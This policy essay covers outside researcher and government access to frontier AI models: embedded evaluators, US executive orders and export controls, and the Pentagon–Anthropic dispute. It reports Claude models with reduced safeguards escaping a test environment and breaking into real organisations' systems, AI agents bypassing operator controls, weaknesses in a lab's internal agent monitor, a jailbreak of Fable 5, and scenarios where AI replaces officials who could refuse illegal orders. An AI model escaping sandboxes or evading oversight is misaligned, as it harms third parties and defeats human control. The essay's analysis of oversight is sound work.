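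OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November, and their terms are much narrower. Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR's first assessment covers one large training run, although METR had proposed a broader survey, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Goodfire, another of the four, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

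| Arrangement | Team and duration | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | One evaluation before release | The model through an API, including a railfree version | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
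| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | Redactions; claims from staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected safety tests | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of OpenAI's assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that such assessments had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but notes that none of them checks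 whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments, the first task in the September pledge.

There are few results so far. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, but doesn't credit the embedded team with either in its list of publications. METR had already reviewed Anthropic's reports from outside. For one of those reviews, it saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Short, focused visits have also produced findings. In three weeks, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents.

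### Designing a programme

Developers currently choose their own evaluators. If a law guarantees access, a regulator or independent panel should admit people on published criteria, such as relevant research experience, a verified identity, adequate security, and no job at or shares in a frontier developer. When developers choose, they can exclude safety researchers, however careful those researchers are. Anthropic picked its Glasswing partners mainly because attacks on their software could affect very many people, so a safety laboratory would not have qualified even with perfect security.

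The number of outsiders a developer can admit depends on how much each may use the model. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers of its own. If 10,000 outsiders used the model as heavily as staff do, total demand would be eleven times as high. If each outsider could use only 1% as much as a staff researcher, all 10,000 would add just 10% to demand. Giving another 100 people a full staff allowance, with fine-tuning and reduced safeguards, would add a further 10%. The large group would look for faults, and the small one would do work that requires the same access as staff. The developer could charge both groups its running costs, with grants for those who can't pay.

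The developer has to log requests to catch misuse, but anyone who reads the logs can also see outsiders' unpublished ideas and which faults they are looking for. Only a separate monitoring team should have access to the logs. If ten thousand users ran 20 sessions a week each, AI could screen all 200,000 sessions and people could read one in a thousand, or 200 a week. Monitoring is harder for users with reduced safeguards, since a red-teamer's requests can look just like an attacker's. These users should register a short plan for each project so the monitoring team can check their requests against it.

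Publication rights must cover models that the developer hasn't released, because the public can't test those models itself. Transluce will examine at least one such model at OpenAI, but it can report its findings only to the company and to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A law could allow redactions for security, personal data and specific trade secrets, and give the developer 30 days to fix a dangerous flaw before publication. It should also let researchers say what access they lacked and how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right as an essential part of Apollo's agreement.

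A researcher who is refused access needs to be able to appeal to someone outside the company. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, but no further. A regulator should decide appeals within ten working days. Even that is a third of the 42 days between Anthropic's first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview and the model's announcement, so researchers should qualify in advance and get access to each new model automatically.

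As with access for rivals, the programme needs to test whether outsiders get the same model as staff. Embedded evaluators are well placed to do this because they can send the same tasks through a staff account and an ordinary researcher's account. The number of tasks they need depends on how much the two versions differ. If the outsiders' version has a success rate eight percentage points lower, and the two versions get different results on one task in five, running the same 240 or so tasks on both would detect the difference as reliably as running a separate set of 590 tasks on each. The evaluators should also check the company's access logs for internal models it never listed.

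### Leaks and misuse

Outside researchers could reveal what an unreleased model can do, and rivals could use that knowledge to choose their own research and attract investors. A small usage allowance for each person limits distillation, but a group that pooled many accounts could still collect a lot of the model's outputs. The main dispute about Kokotajlo's plan is how much such access would speed up rivals, which nobody has measured.

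Embedded evaluators can learn much more because they see code and training data. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic also keeps the embedded team's work from other METR staff, even those on different Anthropic projects. This protects secrets but prevents METR's other experts from checking the team's conclusions. A statute could require conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, both of which are among the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

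Ten thousand vetted and monitored researchers are much less likely to misuse a model than the general public. Biology is the main exception because a single user could do enormous harm. Versions without biological safeguards should go only to specialist teams. Accidents are a risk even with honest evaluators. Kelly's *Anthropic Audited 141,006 Eval Runs* reports that Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models with reduced cyber safeguards got out of an outside evaluator's test environment and broke into real organisations' systems. That is about one run in 47,000, but a large programme could quickly reach that many runs. Anyone testing dangerous abilities should therefore have to use an environment that an inspector has checked for open internet connections. Each added account also creates another set of credentials that attackers could steal, as happened in 2026 with one of METR's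 keys for public models.

### Evaluators who depend on the developer

Lorica compares private AI testers to credit rating agencies, which gave top grades to bad mortgage securities before the financial crisis while being paid by the banks that issued them. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation with its own standards. The comparison with rating agencies only partly fits METR. It takes no payment for its assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months from other sources. But companies give it free use of their models, and it can't assess an internal model unless they grant it access.

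Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. An embedded team that uses the company's hardware and systems can't fully meet that standard. Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there, and that METR's staff have closer social ties to AI companies than an accountant could have with an audit client.

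This dependence may already affect what evaluators publish. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. A reader, citing one of the report's footnotes, commented that companies could leave the exercise silently and that METR set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions. Employees may hold back too. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. All three criticised the new assessments for making it easy to hide things.

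A legal right to access would remove the threat of exclusion, and public funding could replace free computing power, but neither would provide enough people. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers described the agents' work as often wrong or overconfident.

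### Whether chosen outsiders disperse power

Six evaluators inside a company can warn the public that its executives are misusing a model, if they see the misuse and can publish in time, but they can't do much to stop it. Forethought's argument about coups implies that other people need comparable AI to resist a group with exclusive access, and evaluators who are only allowed to study the model can't use it for that purpose.

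Kokotajlo would let ten thousand researchers do only red-teaming and alignment research, and accepts that the same small group would still make the important decisions. Involving that many researchers would make a cover-up harder, and he expects power grabs to become less likely because more people would know what was happening. One respondent to his essay objects that whoever sets an advanced system's goals would hold the power, however well informed everyone else was.

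Parity in using the model would spread power somewhat more, since safety organisations could use it for their own research and planning. But the developer would still run the servers and could cut these organisations off when they needed the model most. A law could forbid this unless a regulator ordered it, though a company trying to seize power might ignore the law. If the organisations all share funders, offices and friends with the developers, parity would only make the privileged group slightly larger. The panel should therefore include universities, journalists and civil liberties groups without such ties, and they should be allowed to use the model for their own work.

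## How to guarantee governments access

Unlike outside researchers, who can warn the public about a dangerous model, government officials can sometimes order its developer to stop using it. But officials who have never used the model have to rely on what the developer tells them. By 2026 the US government had arranged earlier access to frontier models through an executive order, testing agreements and a military purchasing rule. None of these guarantees access to a model that its developer never plans to release.

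### Governments as a counterweight

The case for government access is that officials with models as capable as a developer's own would be harder to mislead, attack or outmanoeuvre. If a company claimed that its new model couldn't break into a power station's network, an agency could test the claim on a replica of the network. Officials could also find flaws in public systems before criminals or foreign spies did. And if executives used an internal model to plan a lobbying campaign or something more harmful, the officials resisting them would have advice of similar quality.

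That last benefit is most relevant to the danger of coups, which Forethought attributes partly to exclusive access. Forethought recommends that developers "share capabilities with multiple independent stakeholders" and that governments build technical capacity in both the executive and the legislature.

Access to the same model doesn't give a government the same power as the developer, which might run 100,000 copies while an agency could afford 100. This difference would hardly matter for checking a single claim, but it would matter a lot in cyber defence, where a government has to search all its software for flaws and an attacker needs to find only one. A guarantee of access should therefore specify an amount of computing power as well as a version of the model.

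Officials who use a developer's model to investigate that developer also have to trust the model, which could have the hidden loyalties that Forethought warns about. An agency could reduce this risk by checking important answers with a rival company's model.

### Testing a model and using it

To test a model, an agency needs access for a few weeks in an isolated environment, often without safeguards. If the agency uses the model in its daily work, it needs access for years, a connection to government data, and notice before anything changes. Testing may be enough to check a developer's claims, but defending public systems and resisting pressure from insiders require continuing use, which a testing agreement may forbid.

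Much government work involves secrets, so staff need security clearances and models have to run on computers approved for classified data. According to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026), Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top-secret government cloud, which has no connection to outside networks. If models' time horizons double every four months, as Anthropic estimated in June, an official who is 18 months behind is using a model with about 1/23 of the newest model's time horizon.

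The developer also has to commit to a level of service, including how much computing power officials get, how soon they get new versions, and how much warning it gives before withdrawing one. The agency needs people who can judge the results. Suppose a model flags 500 possible flaws in a tax authority's software, and 450 are false alarms. Without engineers who can tell the difference, officials could waste months or break a working system with needless repairs.

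### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing. Developers can give the federal government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. They can also work with the government to choose those partners.

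After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models the order covers. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that no civilian regulator makes this decision. The threshold depends on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, so a model that is exceptional at political strategy or AI research but ordinary at hacking could fall outside the order.

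The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals get cyber tools for everyday use, including covered models "where appropriate". The department had to issue guidance within 30 days, but the order did not require developers to deliver models.

The order doesn't oblige developers to offer anything, and since its limit is "up to" 30 days, a developer could offer only three. Its section on frontier models can't serve as authority for mandatory licensing, and nobody can enforce the order against the government in court.

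In practice, companies had less choice. Ten days after the order, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks later, it said this level of government access should not become permanent, according to a Reuters report in TechCentral. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, whose author had worked in the White House and was about to join OpenAI, describes the result as de facto licensing.

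The timing of the 30-day window limits what officials can learn from the order. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to partners on 7 April. If the order had applied then, the window could have opened on 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff got the model. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. A 14-day window would have opened on 24 March, and a 90-day window could have covered all 42 days of Anthropic's internal use. Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release, would not have had a window under any of these limits.

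The White House finished the framework in August but kept it private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. The framework calls for high-security storage, detailed access logs and review by officials from several offices. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. They would then learn more about the finished product but less about the months when only the developer had the model.

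### Agreements with the US testing centre

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has its own agreements with developers. It announced the first ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

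By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from its parent agency, NIST. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. Evaluators from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments.

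CAISI can therefore see models that the executive order's 30-day window would miss. But the announcement doesn't describe a duty to submit every internal model, so CAISI can't be sure it has seen a company's best one.

The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes guidance that CAISSI wrote with two security agencies on AI agents that bypass their operators' controls during training or testing. The recommended steps include notifying the government, but this guidance is also voluntary.

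### The military's 30-day rule

In January 2026 the US Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, adopted a goal of "AI model parity". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains that the department wants to be able to deploy suppliers' latest models within 30 days of public release. The department made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. The Department of War's strategy memo (2026) also gave the armed services 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data, which staff need to put a new model to work.

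Thirty days would be a great improvement on the 18 months for GPT-4. But the rule is meant to keep the military level with the public, and the developer's own staff may be months ahead. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, so the military's deadline would have been 9 July. Anthropic's staff had begun using the comparable Mythos Preview 135 days before that deadline.

In June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models "without delay", according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. But that instruction doesn't give the agencies a right to a model that its developer isn't offering.

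The table applies the American arrangements to Mythos Preview, although the executive order came after its announcement.

| Arrangement | Main purpose | When access starts | Result for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Testing | Before release, on no fixed day | Depends on Anthropic and CAISI |
| Executive Order 14409 | Testing | Up to 30 days before other partners | 8 March at the earliest |
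| Military parity rule | Use | Within 30 days after public release | No deadline without a public release |

### What allies can count on

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests frontier models before release through voluntary arrangements with developers. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. In 2026, it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but didn't get Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which was available only to certain US organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model for testing within a month.

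In late September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior official who said this was "because they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. AISI's early access to Astra is hard to reconcile with this policy, unless American testers had already finished testing it.

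This was a request to wait, and the reports mention no legal order. But a company that refused risked displeasing the White House, according to Politico reporting relayed by Enikos, a Greek news site. The wait could also leave AISI no time with a model before release. If American testing fills the 30 days before partners get access, an ally that has to wait for the results can't start before those partners do. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a partner.

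AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that its "trusted relationships" with developers let it test models that represented jumps in capability across the industry. Those relationships are valuable, but they don't bind the US government. Allies can't count on access even to models already on sale, since the June export controls cut off all foreign nationals. Their most dependable option is a model with public weights, which they can run on their own computers and which the White House framework reportedly doesn't restrict after release. However, such models were less capable than the best closed ones.

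Allied governments could also use their own laws. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model for evaluation, and fine a provider that refuses. It is unclear whether this power covers a model that an American company uses only internally. Britain could make early testing a condition of selling there, but a developer might leave the British market if the US government forbade it to share the model.

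An agreement between the two governments would avoid that conflict. It could, for example, limit the American head start to ten days or let British testers join the American evaluation. The United States might accept because AISI could find dangers that its own testers missed.

### Which public bodies should have access

If only one agency has access, fewer people need clearances and fewer can leak information, but nobody else can catch the agency's mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the executive order for this, because the NSA director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, and it recommends published criteria for trusted partners. The centres don't depend on AI developers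 for money, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors them.

Several agencies could check one another. If each of three agencies had a 30% chance of missing a dangerous capability, and their errors were independent, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. Agencies that share one classified benchmark will tend to make the same errors, so each should design some of its own tests.

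These agencies may all still answer to the same president. A legislature with its own access could check what both the company and the executive tell it. In the United States, Congress could give access to the Government Accountability Office, which already audits federal agencies on its behalf. The office would need its own contract, so that the executive couldn't cancel the service.

Courts need access mainly when they must settle a dispute about a model. Under Anthropic's draft bill, for example, a federal judge would decide whether to halt a dangerous model. The developer and the government might both have used the model, but the judge would have only their competing accounts. Federal judges can already appoint neutral experts, and a statute could require the developer to let one of these experts test the model.

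Forethought advises sharing capabilities with several independent bodies. Following that advice also requires making it hard for any one person to cut off those bodies' access, however many there are.

| Who has access | What the access adds | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| One agency | A quick check on the developer | The developer or the president |
| Several agencies | Different tests and expertise | The same president, or the developer |
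| The legislature | A check on the executive too | The developer, or the executive by delaying staff clearances |
| A court's expert | Neutral evidence in a dispute | The developer, unless the judge can compel access |
| An allied government | Testers who don't answer to Washington | The developer or the US government |

### Whether governments have the expertise

Access is of little use to an agency without skilled staff. Hyperdimensional reports that senior officials fired a new CAISI director, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of his appointment. The remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared. In September CAISI had no permanent director and only a few dozen technical employees, according to Enikos, though Congress and the White House were pushing to give it more resources.

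Hyperdimensional doubts that government agencies can match the salaries, computing power and flexibility that top experts expect. It would rather the government license private auditors. Similarly, the companies that signed the White House's AI accord agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board review of their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The reported milestones don't include government access to models.

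Private auditors could replace some government testing, but they can't defend public systems or help officials resist a company's pressure, so the government would still need its own experts. AISI's record suggests that a government can recruit them with enough money. A law that guarantees access should therefore also fund technical posts.

### Spies and secrecy

Every agency with access gives foreign spies another target. The risk is smaller if officials use an API. But the most secure way to handle government secrets is on a classified network with no outside connection, which needs its own copy of the weights that must also be guarded. NSPM-11 directs agencies to protect frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Several agencies could share one secure facility,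 with separate accounts and logs, instead of each keeping a copy.

The results of government use are sensitive too. The executive order requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws, confirms them and coordinates repairs. A spy who read its list of unrepaired flaws could attack public systems without stealing a model.

Secrecy protects such lists, but it also hides how officials use their access. The testing framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such important technology. The privacy group EPIC argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum,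 Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 only "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

The government has good reason to keep the benchmark questions secret, since developers who saw them could train their models to pass. That reason doesn't apply to the rules for choosing partners, the number of models tested or the length of each test. The government could publish all of these and let a legislative committee with cleared staff see the classified details.

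### Dependence on the supplier

A developer could withdraw a model that a government relies on, raise its price or quietly supply a worse version. NSPM-11 bars vendors from disabling systems that the armed forces depend on, according to The Next Web. But a government can also interrupt its own access for political reasons. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) notes that the same memorandum directs agencies to end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" conflicts with administration policy.

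Forethought recommends buying military AI from several providers, and other agencies could do the same. If one supplier withdrew, they could switch to another's model, although it might be months behind. They would need to connect the backup model to their data beforehand and test it regularly on real work so that it could take over in an emergency.

A statute could make government access more reliable by requiring developers to give listed public bodies access to a model within seven days of first using it for research, whether or not they planned to release it. Under that rule, officials would have had Mythos Preview by 3 March. The law could also reserve a fixed share of computing power for these bodies and require developers to give 90 days' notice before withdrawing the service, except in a security emergency. It would have to give the legislature its share directly, because Hyperdimensional's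 warning about a few powerful groups having exclusive access to frontier AI counts the federal government among those groups.

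## How to keep state access from strengthening the executive

A law that gave officials each new model within seven days of its first use for research would let one administration use every developer's best model, an advantage no AI company's chief executive has. In another country, a ministry or the army might get this access instead. Critics object that government access could strengthen a group that already commands soldiers, police and spies.

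An executive could use frontier models to watch its opponents or to replace staff who might object to its orders. It could also decide who else gets access. Replacing staff with models is still mostly a forecast, but by June 2026 US officials were choosing who could use some models.

### Replacing the people who can refuse

Governments need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and probably prevented something worse. Officials can also delay an order they think is illegal. Even when nobody objects, a large bureaucracy is slow, which limits how much a leader can impose on a country.

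AI that replaced these people would remove both the refusals and the delay, unless somebody had trained it to refuse. Forethought's earlier report on coups describes how this could happen without a plot. In one scenario, an army under pressure to keep up with a rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In another, a popular president installs AI throughout the executive branch with minimal checks on legality. Some officials resign in protest, but the president replaces the staff with loyal AI systems.

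Suppose an illegal order needs the help of 200 people, each with a 2% chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 200 comply is under 2%. If AI replaces all but ten of them, the chance that all ten comply is 82%. Real officials influence one another, so the first figure is probably too low. Copies of a single AI model are the extreme case, because either nearly all of them will comply or nearly all will refuse.

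An access rule could add to this danger, because an agency that received a model without safeguards in order to test it could later use it for tasks that the agency's own staff had refused to do. The law should therefore bar agencies from using test copies in their daily work.

Surveillance is a nearer risk than robot soldiers, because AI can read intercepted messages without a large staff of analysts. Developers often can't tell whether an agency is using their models this way, since government contracts commonly require them to retain no data. Legislatures often lack the access and the skills to find out.

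### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

No US law specifically regulates how the military uses general-purpose AI, so a supplier's own restrictions are one of the few limits on that use. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contractors to accept "all lawful uses", according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). Talks over classified work broke down in early 2026.

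Amodei said in late February that the department had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop its limits. The 1950 law lets the president require companies to put national defence orders first. He added that the department had also threatened to label Anthropic a security risk, which was hard to reconcile with calling Claude essential to national security. The department applied the label, and there is no public record of an order under the Act. Whether the Act could force a company to retrain a model is untested. If it could, officials could use it to avoid any limits in an access law.

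The government usually reserved the label "supply chain risk" for foreign adversaries. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that the White House also considered an executive order against Anthropic. The company sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the results conflicted.

In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the government under the narrower statute, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system. She found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising them, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

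On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other statute, which covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology. The majority held that Anthropic's intentions didn't matter and that the department could reasonably fear the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered lawful and necessary. According to the court record, Claude had refused some requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not a supply chain risk under the statute.

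The ruling let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. It did not ban Claude from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

The Pentagon had a reasonable concern, because commanders need to know whether their software will work, and voters didn't choose Anthropic to set military policy. But the dispute suggests that a supplier's refusal is weak protection against a determined executive, because the government can drop that company and buy from one that agrees. A legislature that wants to prevent mass surveillance has to ban it. Mass surveillance would then no longer be a "lawful use" that the government could punish suppliers for refusing.

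### The June export-control directive

The administration's next action against Anthropic affected far more people. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to the text quoted by News Times (2026), Anthropic needed a licence, until further notice, to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person" anywhere. The order covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

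Lutnick's stated concern was use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters report relayed in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). That evening, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. The company understood that the real worry was a jailbreak, a way of getting around the model's safeguards.

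Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran this test itself, but Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, also saw no factual basis for the order after reading an analysis of Amazon's research. The administration said Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's warning seriously.

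On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations on a list attached to a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) counted more than 100 of them, including major companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". For several days, the government therefore let selected organisations use the more dangerous version while Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, remained unavailable to the public.

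Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government computing power for official testing and earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026).

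Nothing in the reported wording stopped Anthropic's American staff from using either model throughout, so the order widened the internal-public gap.

### The legal basis for the order

The Commerce Department issued the Anthropic order through an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence. It had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the order's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

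Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis uncertain. The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries. For a foreigner inside the United States, it also matters whether Anthropic had "released" any technology. Customers receive answers without seeing the weights or source code, and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Officials could reply that foreign companies copy models through distillation, but the essay points out that the same rules exempt compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

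Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for the evidence, the criteria for lifting the order, and the name of whoever would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They also asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process for controlling new technologies. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had done a review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

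### Officials choosing customers

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes them as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". According to Quartz (2026), Altman wrote in a staff memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer" and that OpenAI had told them this was "not our preferred long term model".

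Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and hadn't expected to need their approval for each customer. The company objected publicly that the process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. It got approval for a broad launch on 8 July.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, describing the arrangement as "No law. No process. No oversight."

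The practice may have become more formal in July. CNBC reported that a new programme called Gold Eagle would let the government decide which partners could join the launch of a new model. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) says the report relied on two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, a similar scheme for cyber defenders, would both need government approval for their partners.

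A White House official denied that the administration approved releases, saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies", according to Quartz. That may be legally correct for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI had agreed to a request. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after Anthropic had lost its best models overnight, and Altman described approval in practice in his memo. The denial doesn't fit Mythos 5 at all, because Lutnick had signed a list of the organisations that could use it.

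| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No customers |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts listed organisations for Mythos 5 | More than 100 US institutions |
| 26 June | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 at the government's request | About 20 companies |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns after Commerce lifts the controls | The public |
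| 8 July | Officials clear GPT-5.6 for a broad launch | The public, once OpenAI launched it |

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, explains how a president could abuse this power. Officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee a new model before an election but refuse it to the Democrats. They could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. Both cases are hypothetical, and none of the accounts of June and July shows that officials chose customers for partisan reasons. But outsiders couldn't easily check this, because the government kept the list of trusted partners secret under the August framework too, according to Fortune (2026).

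### What the executive does better

The executive can act much faster than a legislature. Lutnick stopped Fable 5 three days after its release. If the jailbreak had given strangers the full abilities of Mythos 5, waiting for a vote in Congress could have been disastrous. The Commerce Department also cited its speed when defending its record, pointing out that it had dealt with its concerns about Anthropic within two weeks.

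Officials may also know things they can't publish, so the weak public case for the June order doesn't prove that they lacked a stronger one in secret. The administration had worried that some of the partners using Mythos, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, were too close to China. Anthropic might not have known about such a link, and explaining it in public could have exposed a source.

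The president is also responsible for defending the country, and needs some control over AI tools. An army that has to consult a committee before it uses AI could lose to one that doesn't. Forethought accepts that its proposals might slow the government's adoption of AI, and prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly. Even the Center for American Progress thinks the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and would let Congress give the president temporary power to restrict models.

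The need for speed justifies letting officials act first, but not letting an order run indefinitely. Officials can show secret evidence to a judge with the right clearance. The military's needs abroad don't require giving it unlimited discretion at home.

### Safeguards and the abuses they would stop

A law on government access can limit both what officials do with a model and how they restrict other people's use of it. The last column of the table gives an estimate of what each safeguard would have changed in June 2026.

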